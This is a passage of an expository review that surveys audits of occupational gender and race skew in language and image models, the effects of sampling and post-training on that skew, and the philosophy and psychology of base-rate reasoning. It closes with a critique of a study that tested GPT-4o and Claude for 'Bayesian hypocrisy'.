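| Temperature 0.5 | 94 / 6 | 76 | 0.32 |
| Always the likelier answer | 100 / 0 | 80 | 0 |

Setting the temperature below 1 makes a model's single guesses more accurate, but its outputs as a whole represent the population less accurately. A company that generates 1,000 imaginary surveyors to test a product on would get 1,000 men if the model always picked the more likely gender.

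Temperature divides the logarithm of the odds by *T*. An even split stays even, and at temperatures below 1 any other split becomes more uneven. If a model's estimates were accurate and low temperature were the only distortion, its S-curve would cross the diagonal at 50%, and no minority would become a majority. Real models may not follow this pattern exactly, because temperature acts on one word at a time and a character's sex may depend on several words.

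Image generators have settings with similar effects. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) kept the trained models fixed and changed only how they produced pictures. When Stable Diffusion drew portraits of lawyers, the share matching the male stereotype ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% depending on the number of processing steps. In other models, trained on pictures with a known skew, a higher guidance scale, which makes a picture follow the prompt more closely, could change the output from less skewed than the training pictures to more skewed. An audit therefore tests a model together with its settings.

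### One and a half million invented workers

Van der Linden and colleagues asked four models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium) to generate profiles of US workers in 41 occupations, including gender and ethnicity. Each model produced 10,000 profiles per occupation, except DeepSeek, which produced 1,000. Each request was separate, so a model couldn't balance one profile against another. They compared the results with 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

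The models mostly assigned one sex to each occupation. In the median occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same sex, GPT-4 gave 99% of workers the same sex, and Gemini 89%. Average entropy, which is higher when the sexes are more evenly mixed, ranged from 0.15 for Mistral to 0.45 for Gemini, compared with 0.66 in the official figures.

In 27 of the 164 pairs of occupation and model, the model gave the majority to the wrong sex, and 20 of these reversals favoured women. Picking the likelier sex from accurate estimates can't explain these cases, because it would have exaggerated every majority without reversing any. Only 23% of American chefs are women, yet all four models produced a majority of women, from 59% to 100%. Gemini made women 85% of software developers and 78% of engineers, while the official figures are 20% and 15%.

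The published coefficients lead to the same conclusion. For GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek, the fitted curve reaches 50% when the official share of women is only about 37%, so these models tend to switch from men to women well before women are a majority. Their curves are also too steep, with a β between 9 and 12 in an ordinary regression, compared with about 4.3 for an accurate model. Gemini's β is 4.7, and its curve reaches 50% at about the right place, though many individual occupations lie far from the curve. The paper reports a pooled slope for women only 0.17 above parity, but a single slope can understate how sharply the models switch, because an S-curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends.

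These results show that the models don't simply reflect the workforce, even allowing for low-temperature sampling. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that safety training overcorrects in some models, which would fit the direction of most reversals. They tested only finished models, so they can't show at which stage the change happened.

The same profiles also understate the gender pay gap. In the occupations with enough data to compare, the median gap in the official figures was $7,592 in men's favour, but it was zero for three of the models and $750 for Gemini. A model can therefore exaggerate the gender difference in who does a job while removing the difference in pay, so an auditor has to measure the two separately.

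### Why women are above the official share on average but below it at the median

Van der Linden and colleagues report that the models modestly over-represent women on average, yet their pooled regression has a shift of minus 6.1 points for women. Both results can be correct because the average covers all occupations, while the shift describes the curve at one point, an occupation with 36% women.

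Suppose official figures show that women make up 10, 20, 36, 70 and 80% of workers in five occupations, and a model's outputs show 0, 5, 30, 100 and 100%. The model's average is 47%, about 4 points above the official average, but its figure for the median occupation is 6 points too low. The average rises while the median falls because exaggeration adds more percentage points to the two occupations where women are a majority than it takes away from the other three.

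The sign of the pooled shift also depends on the choice of regression. The main results come from a robust regression, which gives less weight to occupations that strongly influence the fitted curve. In it, the shift is positive for GPT-4 (10.7 points), DeepSeek (9.1) and Mistral (6.9) and negative only for Gemini (−7.6). In the appendix's ordinary regressions, the estimated share of women at the median occupation is 46 or 47% for GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral and 37% for Gemini, so no model falls below the official 36%.

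The ordinary estimates are imprecise because they rest on 41 occupations. GPT-4's has a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 58%. The published significance tests don't show whether the estimates differ from the official share, because they test whether α is zero, which means 50% women. The pooled figure of minus 6.1 is therefore weak evidence that these models show too few women in a typical occupation.

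### Race, and a mismatch between labels

The average gaps for race were much larger. The models under-represented White workers by 31 points and Black workers by 9, and over-represented Hispanic workers by 17 and Asian workers by 12.

Some of the gap for White workers may come from the labels. In the official tables, Hispanic workers also belong to a racial category, so one person can count as both Hispanic and White. The models could give several labels but did so for fewer than 1% of workers. For example, if 50 of 100 workers are White and not Hispanic, 30 are both White and Hispanic, and 20 belong to other groups, the official tables would count 80 as White. A model that described the same people but labeled the 30 only "Hispanic" would appear to be missing 30 White workers.

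Double counting can't explain the more extreme results. In Gemini's output, 99.9% of housekeepers were Hispanic. Asian people's share of biologists in Mistral's output was 87 percentage points above the official figure, and their share of librarians in DeepSeek's was 82 points above. The regressions show slightly negative shifts for Asian workers at the median occupation in GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek, which suggests that much of the average surplus comes from a few occupations like these.

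Black workers make up about 11% of the median occupation, but the fitted curves put them below 1% in all four models. Because the curves stay close to zero for most occupations, their slopes are well below the diagonal's. The paper's scheme classes this as "stereotype reduction", but the slopes are low because the models leave Black workers out, so slopes are hard to interpret without the shift.

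Entropy can mislead in a similar way. Gemini's average entropy for race was 1.26, close to the official 1.32, so the workers it generated were about as racially varied as real ones. But its shift for White workers was the largest of the four models, at minus 44 points for the median occupation.

### More women in stories, more men in pictures

Other audits of written text also find a surplus of women. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to write the opening of a story about a named character in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. They inferred each character's sex from the name. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did so in 5. Averaged across occupations, each model's share of men was 14 to 29 percentage points below the official share.

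This looks like a large shift with the order of occupations mostly intact. Chen and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare that order with labour statistics and with people's ratings of how masculine each job seems. Tau is 1 when two rankings order every pair of occupations the same way and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. All ten models were closer to the ratings than to the statistics, and they conclude that the models follow stereotypes more than facts.

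But the differences are often small. GPT-4o scored 0.57 against the ratings and 0.54 against the statistics, so it agreed with them on about 78% and 77% of pairs. The ratings also have an advantage because they cover writers and authors separately, while the official tables have one figure for both and so can't be used to rank one above the other.

Image generators tend to overrepresent men. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 commercial models on 75 prompts about people at work, split evenly between stereotypically male jobs, stereotypically female jobs and jobs that are neither. The table shows the percentage of men, including results for two of the models.

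| Type of job | US labour data | All 13 models | Gen-4 | Nova Canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81 | 93 | 96 | 64 |
| Neither | 50 | 68 | 40 | 44 |
| Stereotypically female | 17 | 23 | 4 | 38 |

On average across the models, the images showed more men than the labour data in every row, so the main pattern is a shift towards men. The paper reports that the models amplified stereotypes in both directions, showing fewer men than the labour data in stereotypically female jobs, but its averages contradict this.

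Runway's Gen-4 and Amazon's Nova Canvas have almost the same share of men overall, 47% and 49%, but Gen-4 exaggerates the gender differences between jobs while Nova Canvas dampens them. Contreras measures this by comparing each model's distance from an even split with that of the labour data. Gen-4 is 44% further from an even split than the labour data, and Nova Canvas is 59% closer. Contreras ranks Nova Canvas first for fairness because the paper's target is an even split. Both models are wrong by the accuracy standard, because neither matches the labour data.

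There is little evidence about individual models. Each model produced one picture per prompt, so each figure for Gen-4 and Nova Canvas is based on 24 or 25 pictures. Contreras also works for the company that sells the evaluation tool, and used language models to collect the labour statistics.

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, found a much stronger shift in four versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator. They generated 8,000 pictures covering 20 occupations, and 76.4% showed men. Even in ten occupations they classed as historically female, 57.6% of the pictures showed men. Women are 82% of American social workers but only 22% of those version 2.1 drew. In the official figures, 48% of scientists are women, compared with between 1% and 18% of the scientists drawn by the four versions.

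The average gap from the official share of women was about 27 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, grew to 31 in SDXL and fell to 20 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Results from this newest version also varied the most with the wording of the prompt, so an audit with a single prompt might have missed the improvement or overstated it. An automatic classifier judged the sex of the people in the pictures and agreed with a human reviewer in 48 of 50 cases. Errors at that rate couldn't account for gaps of 60 points.

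All these audits use American labour statistics. The chatbots' stories have too many women, while Stable Diffusion's pictures have too many men. The same workforce can't explain both patterns, so at least one must come from the training data, the training methods or the prompts.

### Amplification of the training data

The audits so far measure exaggeration relative to the workforce. Roos and colleagues warn that this comparison can't show whether a model copied a skew from its training data or exaggerated it. A developer can correct a copied skew by changing the data, but would need to change the training or the sampling to correct skew that the model added.

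Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, made the comparison with training data for Stable Diffusion. If *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures of an occupation and *D* the percentage in the training pictures, their measure is:

amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*D* − 50|

Women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones. Their share was 25 points from an even split in the training pictures and 40 points from it in the generated ones, so the amplification was 15 points. The average across 62 occupations was 12.57 points.

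But most of this came from a mismatch between the prompts and the training captions. The researchers' prompts never mentioned a person's sex, while about 60% of the training captions did. Because of reporting bias, captions mention sex more often when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the pictures of female mechanics had a caption that gave their sex, against 30% for male mechanics. Among engineers whose captions didn't mention sex, only 10% were women, the same share as in the model's images.

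When Seshadri and colleagues kept only the captions that lacked such words and were closest to their prompts, average amplification fell to 4.35 points. When they used the training captions as prompts, it fell to 0.68. So the model mostly reproduced its training data when the prompts resembled that data. However, the measure would miss reversals like those of the chefs, because the researchers left out occupations where the majority sex changed between training and output.

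Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, made a similar comparison for text using OLMo 7B, whose developers published its training data. In that data, only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The base model, before any post-training, followed this pattern closely but showed slightly fewer women. That small difference might come from the kind of mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues found, since the training sentences were far more varied than the prompts.

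Thaler and colleagues also report that sampling settings and the type of prompt explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. This is consistent with how temperature works. Low temperature reduces women's share in mostly male jobs and increases it in mostly female ones, so the effects partly cancel out in a test for a change in the overall share.

### Changes during post-training

The base version of OLMo 7B under-represented women, while its two post-trained versions showed many more. The version with the most post-training over-represented women in most occupations, although traditionally male jobs still had comparatively few women. Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast between modern chatbots and GPT-2 XL, which predates the widespread use of such post-training. GPT-2 XL's protagonists were 82% male. But it also differs from the chatbots in size, age and training data,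 so the comparison can suggest, but not establish, that post-training caused the difference.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) provides better evidence by tracking one model, OLMo 3 7B, at four points in its training: as a base model, after fine-tuning on example answers, after training on preferences between pairs of answers, and after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. At each point the model wrote stories about people in 15 occupations, with or without a university degree, at four sampling temperatures. This gave 9,600 stories from prompts that left the person's sex open. A second model then classified the sex of each story's subject.

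The results are odds ratios. The odds of a woman are the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man, and an odds ratio of 2 means these odds have doubled.

| Stage | Odds ratio relative to the base model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| Preference training | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 |

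An odds ratio of 3.14 would raise women's share from 36% to 64% in one occupation, but only from 2% to 6% in another, so post-training can greatly increase the number of women overall and still leave the carpenters almost all male. Occupation still had by far the strongest influence. The odds of the model producing a woman were more than a thousand times higher for secretaries than for carpenters.

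The increase over the base model is clear at every stage. The steady rise from one stage to the next is less certain, because the three intervals overlap heavily. The base model received the start of a story to continue, while the later versions received an instruction to write one, so some of the first jump may come from the prompt. The regression also assumes that each stage multiplies the odds by the same amount in every occupation, so it measures a shift but doesn't test whether exaggeration changed as well.

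Post-training can't be the whole explanation. The base version of OLMo 3 already gave women more than their official share in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered, whereas the older OLMo base model had shown too few women. The newer model's training data may differ in this respect, but the prompts also differed. Gadhia and colleagues told the model to fill in missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity, which might lead a model to generate more women, while Thaler and colleagues used neutral openings such as "On a typical day".

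Gadhia and colleagues counted gendered words in the fine-tuning data to find out whether it caused the increase. Female words outnumbered male ones by 7.7% (2,412,130 to 2,239,724). If the stories had matched that balance, the odds of a character being a woman would be about 1.08, far too low to explain an odds ratio of 2.31 across occupations. Mentions of most of the 15 occupations in the data were also predominantly male, which should have pushed the stories toward men.

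These counts rule out the possibility that the model simply copies word frequencies, but the fine-tuning data could still be responsible. The count of occupations covered only the users' messages, while fine-tuning teaches a model to produce the answers. If the invented characters in the example answers are usually women, the model could learn that habit from a small part of the data, and neither count would reveal it. A direct test would be to swap the sexes of those characters, fine-tune the same base model again and repeat the audit.

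## Using group statistics in judgments about one person

Even if a model's estimate of the share of women among surveyors is correct, it leaves open what to conclude about one particular surveyor. Bayes' rule combines the group's base rate with evidence about the individual, such as a name, a certificate or a witness's report. Since the 1970s, psychologists and philosophers have argued about whether people follow the rule and whether they should.

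### The taxicab problem

A cab hits someone at night and drives off. In the city, 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue. A court finds that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time in such light. How likely is it that the cab was blue?

Out of 100 cabs, 15 are blue, and the witness would call 12 of those 15 blue. The witness would also call 17 of the 85 green cabs blue. Only 12 of the 29 cabs that the witness calls blue really are blue, so the answer is 12 ÷ 29, or about 41%.

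The same calculation is shorter in odds. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it:

(15 ÷ 85) × 4 = 12 ÷ 17

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1982), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, reported that the most common answer was 80%, the witness's accuracy. When they left the witness out, nearly everyone answered 15%. So people knew how to use the base rate, but ignored it once they had a witness. In another version, the two companies were equal in size, but green cabs were involved in 85% of accidents. The median answer fell to 60%, closer to the 41% that Bayes' rule still gives. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people largely ignore a base rate that is only a background statistic, but give it some weight when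 they can interpret it causally, for instance by assuming that green cabs have reckless drivers.

Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, describes the base-rate fallacy as confusing the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Dethier's example is a disease that one person in a thousand has, and a test that is wrong 5% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If a person picked at random tests positive, the chance that they have the disease is only about 2%, not the 95% people often give, because there are so many more healthy people than sick ones that false positives far outnumber true positives.

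### Cohen on which base rate is relevant

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (1981), in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, defended the people who answered 80%. He argued that the witness's accuracy depends on things like eyesight and street lighting, which stay the same however many green cabs the city has. On his view, the mix of cabs can't change the probability that the witness is right, because it has no causal influence on this sighting.

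Cohen offered a medical parallel in which a patient has either disease A or disease B, and A is 19 times as common. A test that is right 80% of the time for each disease indicates B. By Bayes' rule, the chance of B is still only 4 in 23. Cohen thought a hospital administrator planning for many patients could use that figure, but that the individual patient should trust the test and take the treatment for B.

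Bayesians reply that Cohen confuses two kinds of accuracy. The witness correctly identifies 80% of the cabs of each colour, but only 41% of the witness's "blue" reports are right. If the city had no blue cabs, every "blue" report would be wrong, however good the witness's eyesight. Cohen's argument about the medical case fails in the same way. Of every 23 patients whose test indicates B, 19 have A, and following Cohen's advice would give each of those 19 individuals the wrong treatment.

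Cohen makes a stronger point when he asks whether the city's cabs are the right reference class. The 15% figure applies only if the cab in the accident is like a random draw from all the city's cabs. If half the cabs working near the scene that night were blue, the odds before the witness spoke would be even, and the answer would be exactly 80%. People who gave that answer may have assumed something like this, though it isn't part of the problem.

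Statisticians widely accept base rates when a case is drawn at random, as Dethier's account of a related dispute shows. Classical statisticians usually avoid giving hypotheses a probability before seeing the data, but they use a population's known frequency as a Bayesian would when a case is drawn from it at random. In the disease example, the person is picked at random, so the 2% base rate is reliable. It would be less reliable for a patient who went to a doctor with symptoms, because such patients are more likely than average to be ill.

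The psychologist Michael Birnbaum (1983), in *Base Rates in Bayesian Inference*, pointed out that a witness who knows that most cabs are green will tend to say "green" when unsure. If the court tested the witness on equal numbers of each colour, the 80% figure might not hold on the street. Under a standard model of noisy perception, a witness with the same eyesight who tried to make as few mistakes as possible in this city would call about 43% of the blue cabs blue and about 3% of the green cabs blue. A report of "blue" would then be right about 71% of the time.

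Such a witness has already taken the base rate into account. If a computer program's probabilities are calibrated for the population it will serve, they too already reflect that population's base rate, and a user who adjusts for it again counts it twice.

### Koehler on whether people neglect base rates

In *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* (1996), Jonathan Koehler argued that psychologists had overstated the fallacy. He interpreted the experiments as showing that people almost always give base rates some weight. People give base rates more weight when they have learned them from experience, when the figures are counts of cases instead of percentages, and when the other evidence is weak.

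In a famous experiment from *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer. They told one group that the sketches came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another that they came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The first group's average answer was 50%, and the second's was 55%. The base rate did affect the answers, as Koehler says, so it is too strong to say that people ignore base rates. But people in this experiment gave them far too little weight. By Bayes' rule, the odds should have differed between the groups by a factor of about 5.4, and they differed by a factor of about 1.2.

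More recent work has also found that people neglect base rates. *Base Rate Neglect as a Source of Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* reports four experiments with 9,002 participants, who received accurate information about the make-up of a pool's top performers. Suppose a pool has 80 men and 20 women, and the top ten are eight men and two women. Men and women did equally well, since one in ten of each reached the top, but someone who looks only at the top ten will think that men are better. Participants made this kind of mistake and underestimated people from the smaller group. In this example, ignoring the base rate is unfair to women, whereas in many other cases the complaint is that somebody used a base rate.

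Koehler also argued that researchers can't call an answer wrong just because it departs from Bayes' rule. They must first check that the rule's assumptions hold and ask what the person was trying to achieve. Real base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable or out of date. A juror who doubts that the city's cab figures apply to one street at midnight has a good reason to give them less weight.

This objection is strongest outside the laboratory. In the taxicab problem the figures are stipulated, so a person who accepts them all and still answers 80% is being inconsistent. But an employer with an old national statistic about a loosely defined group may do better to rely on the applicant's own record. Still, doubt about a base rate justifies a wider range of plausible answers, and seldom justifies acting as if the groups were known to be the same.

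### How evidence about the individual reduces the group difference

A base rate affects a judgment about one person only if the groups differ in how common the trait is, the other evidence leaves some doubt, and group membership adds information to that evidence.

Suppose a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and there is a 70% chance that the man is the doctor. One of them then does something that doctors do more often than nurses. The table shows the chance that this person is the doctor as the evidence gets stronger, assuming the evidence is equally strong for both sexes.

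| Likelihood ratio | If it was the man | If it was the woman | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 70% | 30% | 40 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 56.3% | 31.3 |
| 10 | 95.9% | 81.1% | 14.8 |
| 100 | 99.6% | 97.7% | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 99.96% | 99.77% | 0.2 |
| Unlimited (nurses never do it) | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The odds for the man are about 5.4 times the odds for the woman in every row except the last. The percentages converge because both approach 100%, where even a large difference in odds makes only a small difference in probability.

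When a trait is rare, evidence about individuals can widen the gap between the estimates for members of two groups before narrowing it. Suppose 2% of one group and 1% of another have the trait. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 50 raises the probabilities to about 51% and 34%, so the gap grows from 1 point to 17. Moderate evidence about an individual can therefore make group membership matter more to the final judgment, and an employer or a court can't assume that having some individual evidence makes it negligible.

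Evidence can also make the base rate irrelevant without being conclusive. Suppose 90% of trainee surveyors who take a preparatory course pass the licensing exam, against 30% of those who don't. If 80% of the women and 40% of the men take the course, 78% of the women will pass and 54% of the men. For someone who knows nothing else about a trainee, sex is quite informative. But if the course explains the whole difference, a trainee who took it has a 90% chance of passing, whether man or woman. Statisticians say that the course *screens off* sex:

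P(pass | course, woman) = P(pass | course, man)

Once the course has been taken into account, rating this trainee as more likely to pass because she is a woman counts the course twice, which is inaccurate as well as unfair. An auditor can test whether the evidence screens off sex by comparing the pass rates of men and women who have the same evidence. If the rates differ, sex still carries information. The witness's report in the taxicab problem doesn't screen off the mix of cabs, because the share of "blue" reports that are right depends on the share of cabs that are blue.

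People sometimes keep relying on a base rate when they should drop it. In *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment* (Cao and Banaji, 2016), participants learned facts about two individuals that settled a question they might otherwise have answered using gender stereotypes. Their explicit beliefs followed the facts, but their implicit beliefs, which psychologists measure indirectly, kept following the base rate even when the facts contradicted it.

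In *Statistically inaccurate and morally unfair judgements via base rate intrusion*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2017) built tasks in which the accurate answer was also the fair one. They compared social base rates with a base rate about spoons, in which intact spoons tend to be metal and broken ones plastic. A person who uses the spoon statistic may be right or wrong, but does not violate anyone's rights.

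### People who used a base rate and condemned someone else for it

Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) argue in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others* that if a man and a woman have each performed surgery, the man is more likely to be a doctor. Their argument needs two premises: that most doctors are men, and that not everyone who performs surgery is a doctor. For the second, they note that some nurses remove skin cancers. The likelihood ratio is therefore large but finite, so a small difference remains between the man's and the woman's probability of being a doctor.

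Of the 199 participants, 93% said the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors. The participants then read about "Person X", who said the man was more likely, and rated that statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. The average rating was 2.28, well below the midpoint of 4. In another experiment, participants could share 30 cents with Person X. They gave 4 cents on average if Person X had said the man was more likely to be a doctor, and 10 cents if Person X had said the two were equally likely.

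The reaction depended on the occupation. When Person X said that a man who had carved up a pig was more likely to be a butcher than a woman who had done the same, the ratings were only slightly negative, and the ratings for firefighters and construction workers were similar. Base rates alone can't explain the difference between occupations, because butchers and doctors have a similar balance of men and women. Cao and colleagues suggest that the job's status or the strength of its norm of equality may matter.

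They also asked people for their own probabilities, and Vitali and Banaji (2026) reanalysed these data in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*. In the most direct test, 348 participants considered a pilot and a flight attendant, one a man and one a woman, and learned that one had talked to air traffic control. Their median estimate of the probability that this person was the pilot was 93.5% if the person was a man and 77.5% if the person was a woman. Later in the same session, the participants rated Person X's statement about the doctors 3.29 on average.

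The apparent double standard is clearer for some participants than for others. Those who judged Person X more kindly tended to show a larger gap between men and women in their own estimates, as consistent people would. Only 37 participants gave Person X the lowest rating on everything. A regression puts the gap in their own estimates at about 10 points, but the raw difference in so small a group could easily be chance. Cao and colleagues themselves say the two responses can be reconciled if people attend to different base rates in the two tasks.

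The size of the real difference matters too. Suppose the starting odds are 70 to 30, and a quarter of doctors perform surgery but only one nurse in a thousand does. The likelihood ratio is 250, so the chance of being the doctor is 99.8% for a man who operated and 99.1% for a woman. Person X is right that the man is more likely to be the doctor, but the difference is less than one percentage point. In another version, Person X said that the man was 8 points more likely. With the same starting odds, that would be correct only if surgery were about 21 times as common among doctors as among nurses. Participants who called this version inaccurate may have been right.

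### The same tasks given to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Vitali and Banaji ran five experiments on two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and collected 5,040 responses. Both models are considerably less capable than those of late 2026. In the first main study, each model answered the doctor-and-nurse problem 420 times. It estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, revised that estimate after being told that the man or the woman had performed surgery, and estimated what percentages of doctors and nurses perform surgery. The second main study had 840 sessions per model, each beginning with the pilot problem, followed by unrelated trivia and then Person X's statement about the doctors.

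In the doctor problem, the models' starting estimates were close to people's. The median estimate of the chance that the man was the doctor was 73% for GPT-4o, 67% for Claude and 70% for people. In the pilot problem, the models' estimates for the man were higher, at 90% and 95%, compared with 80% for people.

Question order had large effects. Claude's median starting estimate in the doctor problem was 71% when the question about the percentages of doctors and nurses who operate came first, and 50% when it came last. In the pilot problem, the same change moved GPT-4o's starting estimate from 95% to 80%. People's answers shifted with the order in the doctor problem but not in the pilot problem. Because the two models' starting estimates moved so much with question order, they are weak evidence of a settled belief about how many doctors or pilots are men.

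In the second study, both models judged Person X more harshly than people did, with average ratings of 2.15 for GPT-4o and 1.01 for Claude, compared with 3.29 for people. Claude gave the lowest possible rating on all four scales in 809 of its 840 sessions. In a version of the money game with imaginary cents, Claude always gave 15 cents to a Person X who called the man and woman equally likely, and nothing to one who favoured the man. GPT-4o gave about 14 or 15 cents to both.

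The sessions used eight variations of one procedure, so the 840 repetitions show that Claude's response was stable, but not that it would extend to other cases. In a pilot study with other occupations, the ratings varied widely. Claude's average was 1.06 for the statement about butchers and 2.39 for the one about firefighters. Both models' ratings also depended on whether the prompt mentioned the man or the woman first.

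Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models use base rates themselves and then condemn someone else for doing so, a "Bayesian hypocrisy" that people also show, but less strongly.

### Whether the charge of hypocrisy holds

The models' own figures undermine this conclusion. Asked what percentage of nurses perform surgery, Claude answered 0% in all 420 sessions and GPT-4o in 417. If nurses never operate, anyone who operated must be the doctor, as in the last row of the table of likelihood ratios, and a man and a woman who both operated are equally certain to be doctors. By the models' figures, Person X is wrong, and a consistent judge would give a low rating for accuracy.

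The models didn't make Person X's judgment about doctors either. In the first study, GPT-4o put the probability that the person who had operated was the doctor at 96% for a man and 95% for a woman, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Claude's averages were 98% and 99%. When asked directly in the second study, both models called the man and the woman equally likely in all 840 sessions.

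Vitali and Banaji come close to this objection but don't answer it. They point out that the 0% estimates make the Bayesian answer 100% for either sex, and they treat this as a sign that the models apply rigid rules, but they don't extend the point to Person X's statement. They discuss a different rival explanation, that a model might infer that Person X is prejudiced. They reply that the model had just made a similar judgment itself in the same session, although that judgment was about pilots.

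The objection is limited because the models gave the 0% estimates for nurses and the ratings of Person X in different sessions. A model might have used a different figure when it gave its ratings. That seems unlikely, since 837 of 840 answers were the same, but the second study didn't test this.

The models still made a different error. Some nurses do perform minor surgery, so 0% is false and Person X's statement is true by a small margin. The models were wrong about nurses, and therefore about Person X, by the accuracy standard, but their verdict on Person X met the coherence standard because it followed from what they had said.

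The pilot problem supports part of the charge. The models nearly always said that no flight attendants talk to air traffic control, which again implies an estimate of 100% for either sex. Yet GPT-4o's average estimate was 98% for a man and 92% for a woman, and Claude's averages were 99% and 95%. So both models treated men and women differently where their own figures gave no reason to, and later in the same session condemned someone for favouring a man. This was inconsistent, but the models' reasoning about the pilots was unsound, so they don't fit the description of a sound reasoner who condemns sound reasoning.

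The gap may also depend on the order of the questions. In the doctor problem, when Claude had first answered that no nurses operate, it gave exactly 100% for both sexes every time. Analyzing the pilot estimates by both sex and order could show whether the gap remains after a model has given the figure that rules it out.

The firefighter results may support the charge better than the doctor results do. Many people who aren't firefighters have put out a fire, so the likelihood ratio is modest and the base rate matters. Person X's claim that the man is more likely to be a firefighter is then correct by a clear margin. Claude answered that the man and the woman were equally likely in only 81 of its 210 firefighter sessions and rejected that answer in the other 61%. But its median rating of Person X's statement was 2.5, so it must have rated the statement 2.5 or below in at least 105 sessions.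 In at least 24 of those, Claude had rejected the "equally likely" answer.

In those sessions Claude probably condemned a claim that it had just accepted. This is uncertain because the answers that Vitali and Banaji call Bayesian may include some that said the man was less likely, not more likely. Their figure for people in the money experiment, 8.7%, seems to combine the 6% who favoured the man with the 3% who favoured the woman in Cao and colleagues' original report. Vitali and Banaji have published their data, so other researchers could check.

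Even agreeing with Person X and then giving a low rating isn't always hypocritical, because someone can think a statement is accurate and still object to it as unfair, as many critics of group evidence do. Two of the four scales measure fairness and justness, and for firefighters Claude averaged about 1.9 on those two, compared with 2.9 on accuracy and intelligence. But 2.9 is also below the midpoint, and a judge who agrees with a claim has no obvious reason to call it inaccurate.

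A cleaner test would use one case throughout, with evidence that the model considers inconclusive. The model would estimate how likely a man who put out a fire is to be a firefighter, then do the same for a woman. In a later session, it would be told that the two estimates came from Person X and would rate their accuracy and fairness separately. A low accuracy rating for its own estimates would show the inconsistency directly.

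## Testing for consistency, and when inconsistency does no harm

In Vitali and Banaji's pilot problem, the models nearly always denied that flight attendants talk to air traffic control, yet they weren't certain that a woman who had done so was the pilot. We can see that these answers conflict without knowing how many pilots are men. It is harder to say how much such an inconsistency matters, and psychologists have argued about that for decades.

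### What coherence requires

Most tests use one of three rules. The complement rule requires the probabilities of a claim and its negation to add up to 1, so a model that gives a surveyor a 30% chance of being a woman must give a 70% chance of not being one. Under the conjunction rule, two things together can't be more likely than either of them alone, as in the earlier example of the woman surveyor with a degree. The law of total probability says that an overall probability is the weighted average of the probabilities in each case. In the earlier example, 20% of beacon surveyors are recent recruits, half of those are women, and so are 12.5% of the rest:

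P(woman) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.2

A model that gives all three of those figures and then puts women at 30% of surveyors contradicts itself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces one argument for obeying the rules of probability to a passing remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. In its worked example, someone believes a claim to degree 0.51 and its negation also to degree 0.51. This person will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true, and another 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. A bookmaker who sells both bets collects $1.02 and pays out exactly $1 whatever happens. A set of bets that is certain to lose money is called a Dutch book. The argument is strongest for a model that sets prices or odds, and weaker for one that only answers questions.

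The philosopher James Joyce offered an argument in 1998 that doesn't involve betting. It uses a measure of inaccuracy, such as the squared distance between each probability and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). The table scores three sets of estimates about one randomly chosen beacon surveyor. Lower scores are better.

| Estimates for woman / man | Score if a woman | Score if a man | Average when 20% are women |
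|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 90% (incoherent) | 1.30 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 20% / 80% | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

The second set beats the first whether the surveyor is a woman or a man. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is more accurate however the world turns out, provided that the measure of inaccuracy meets certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* discusses these conditions.

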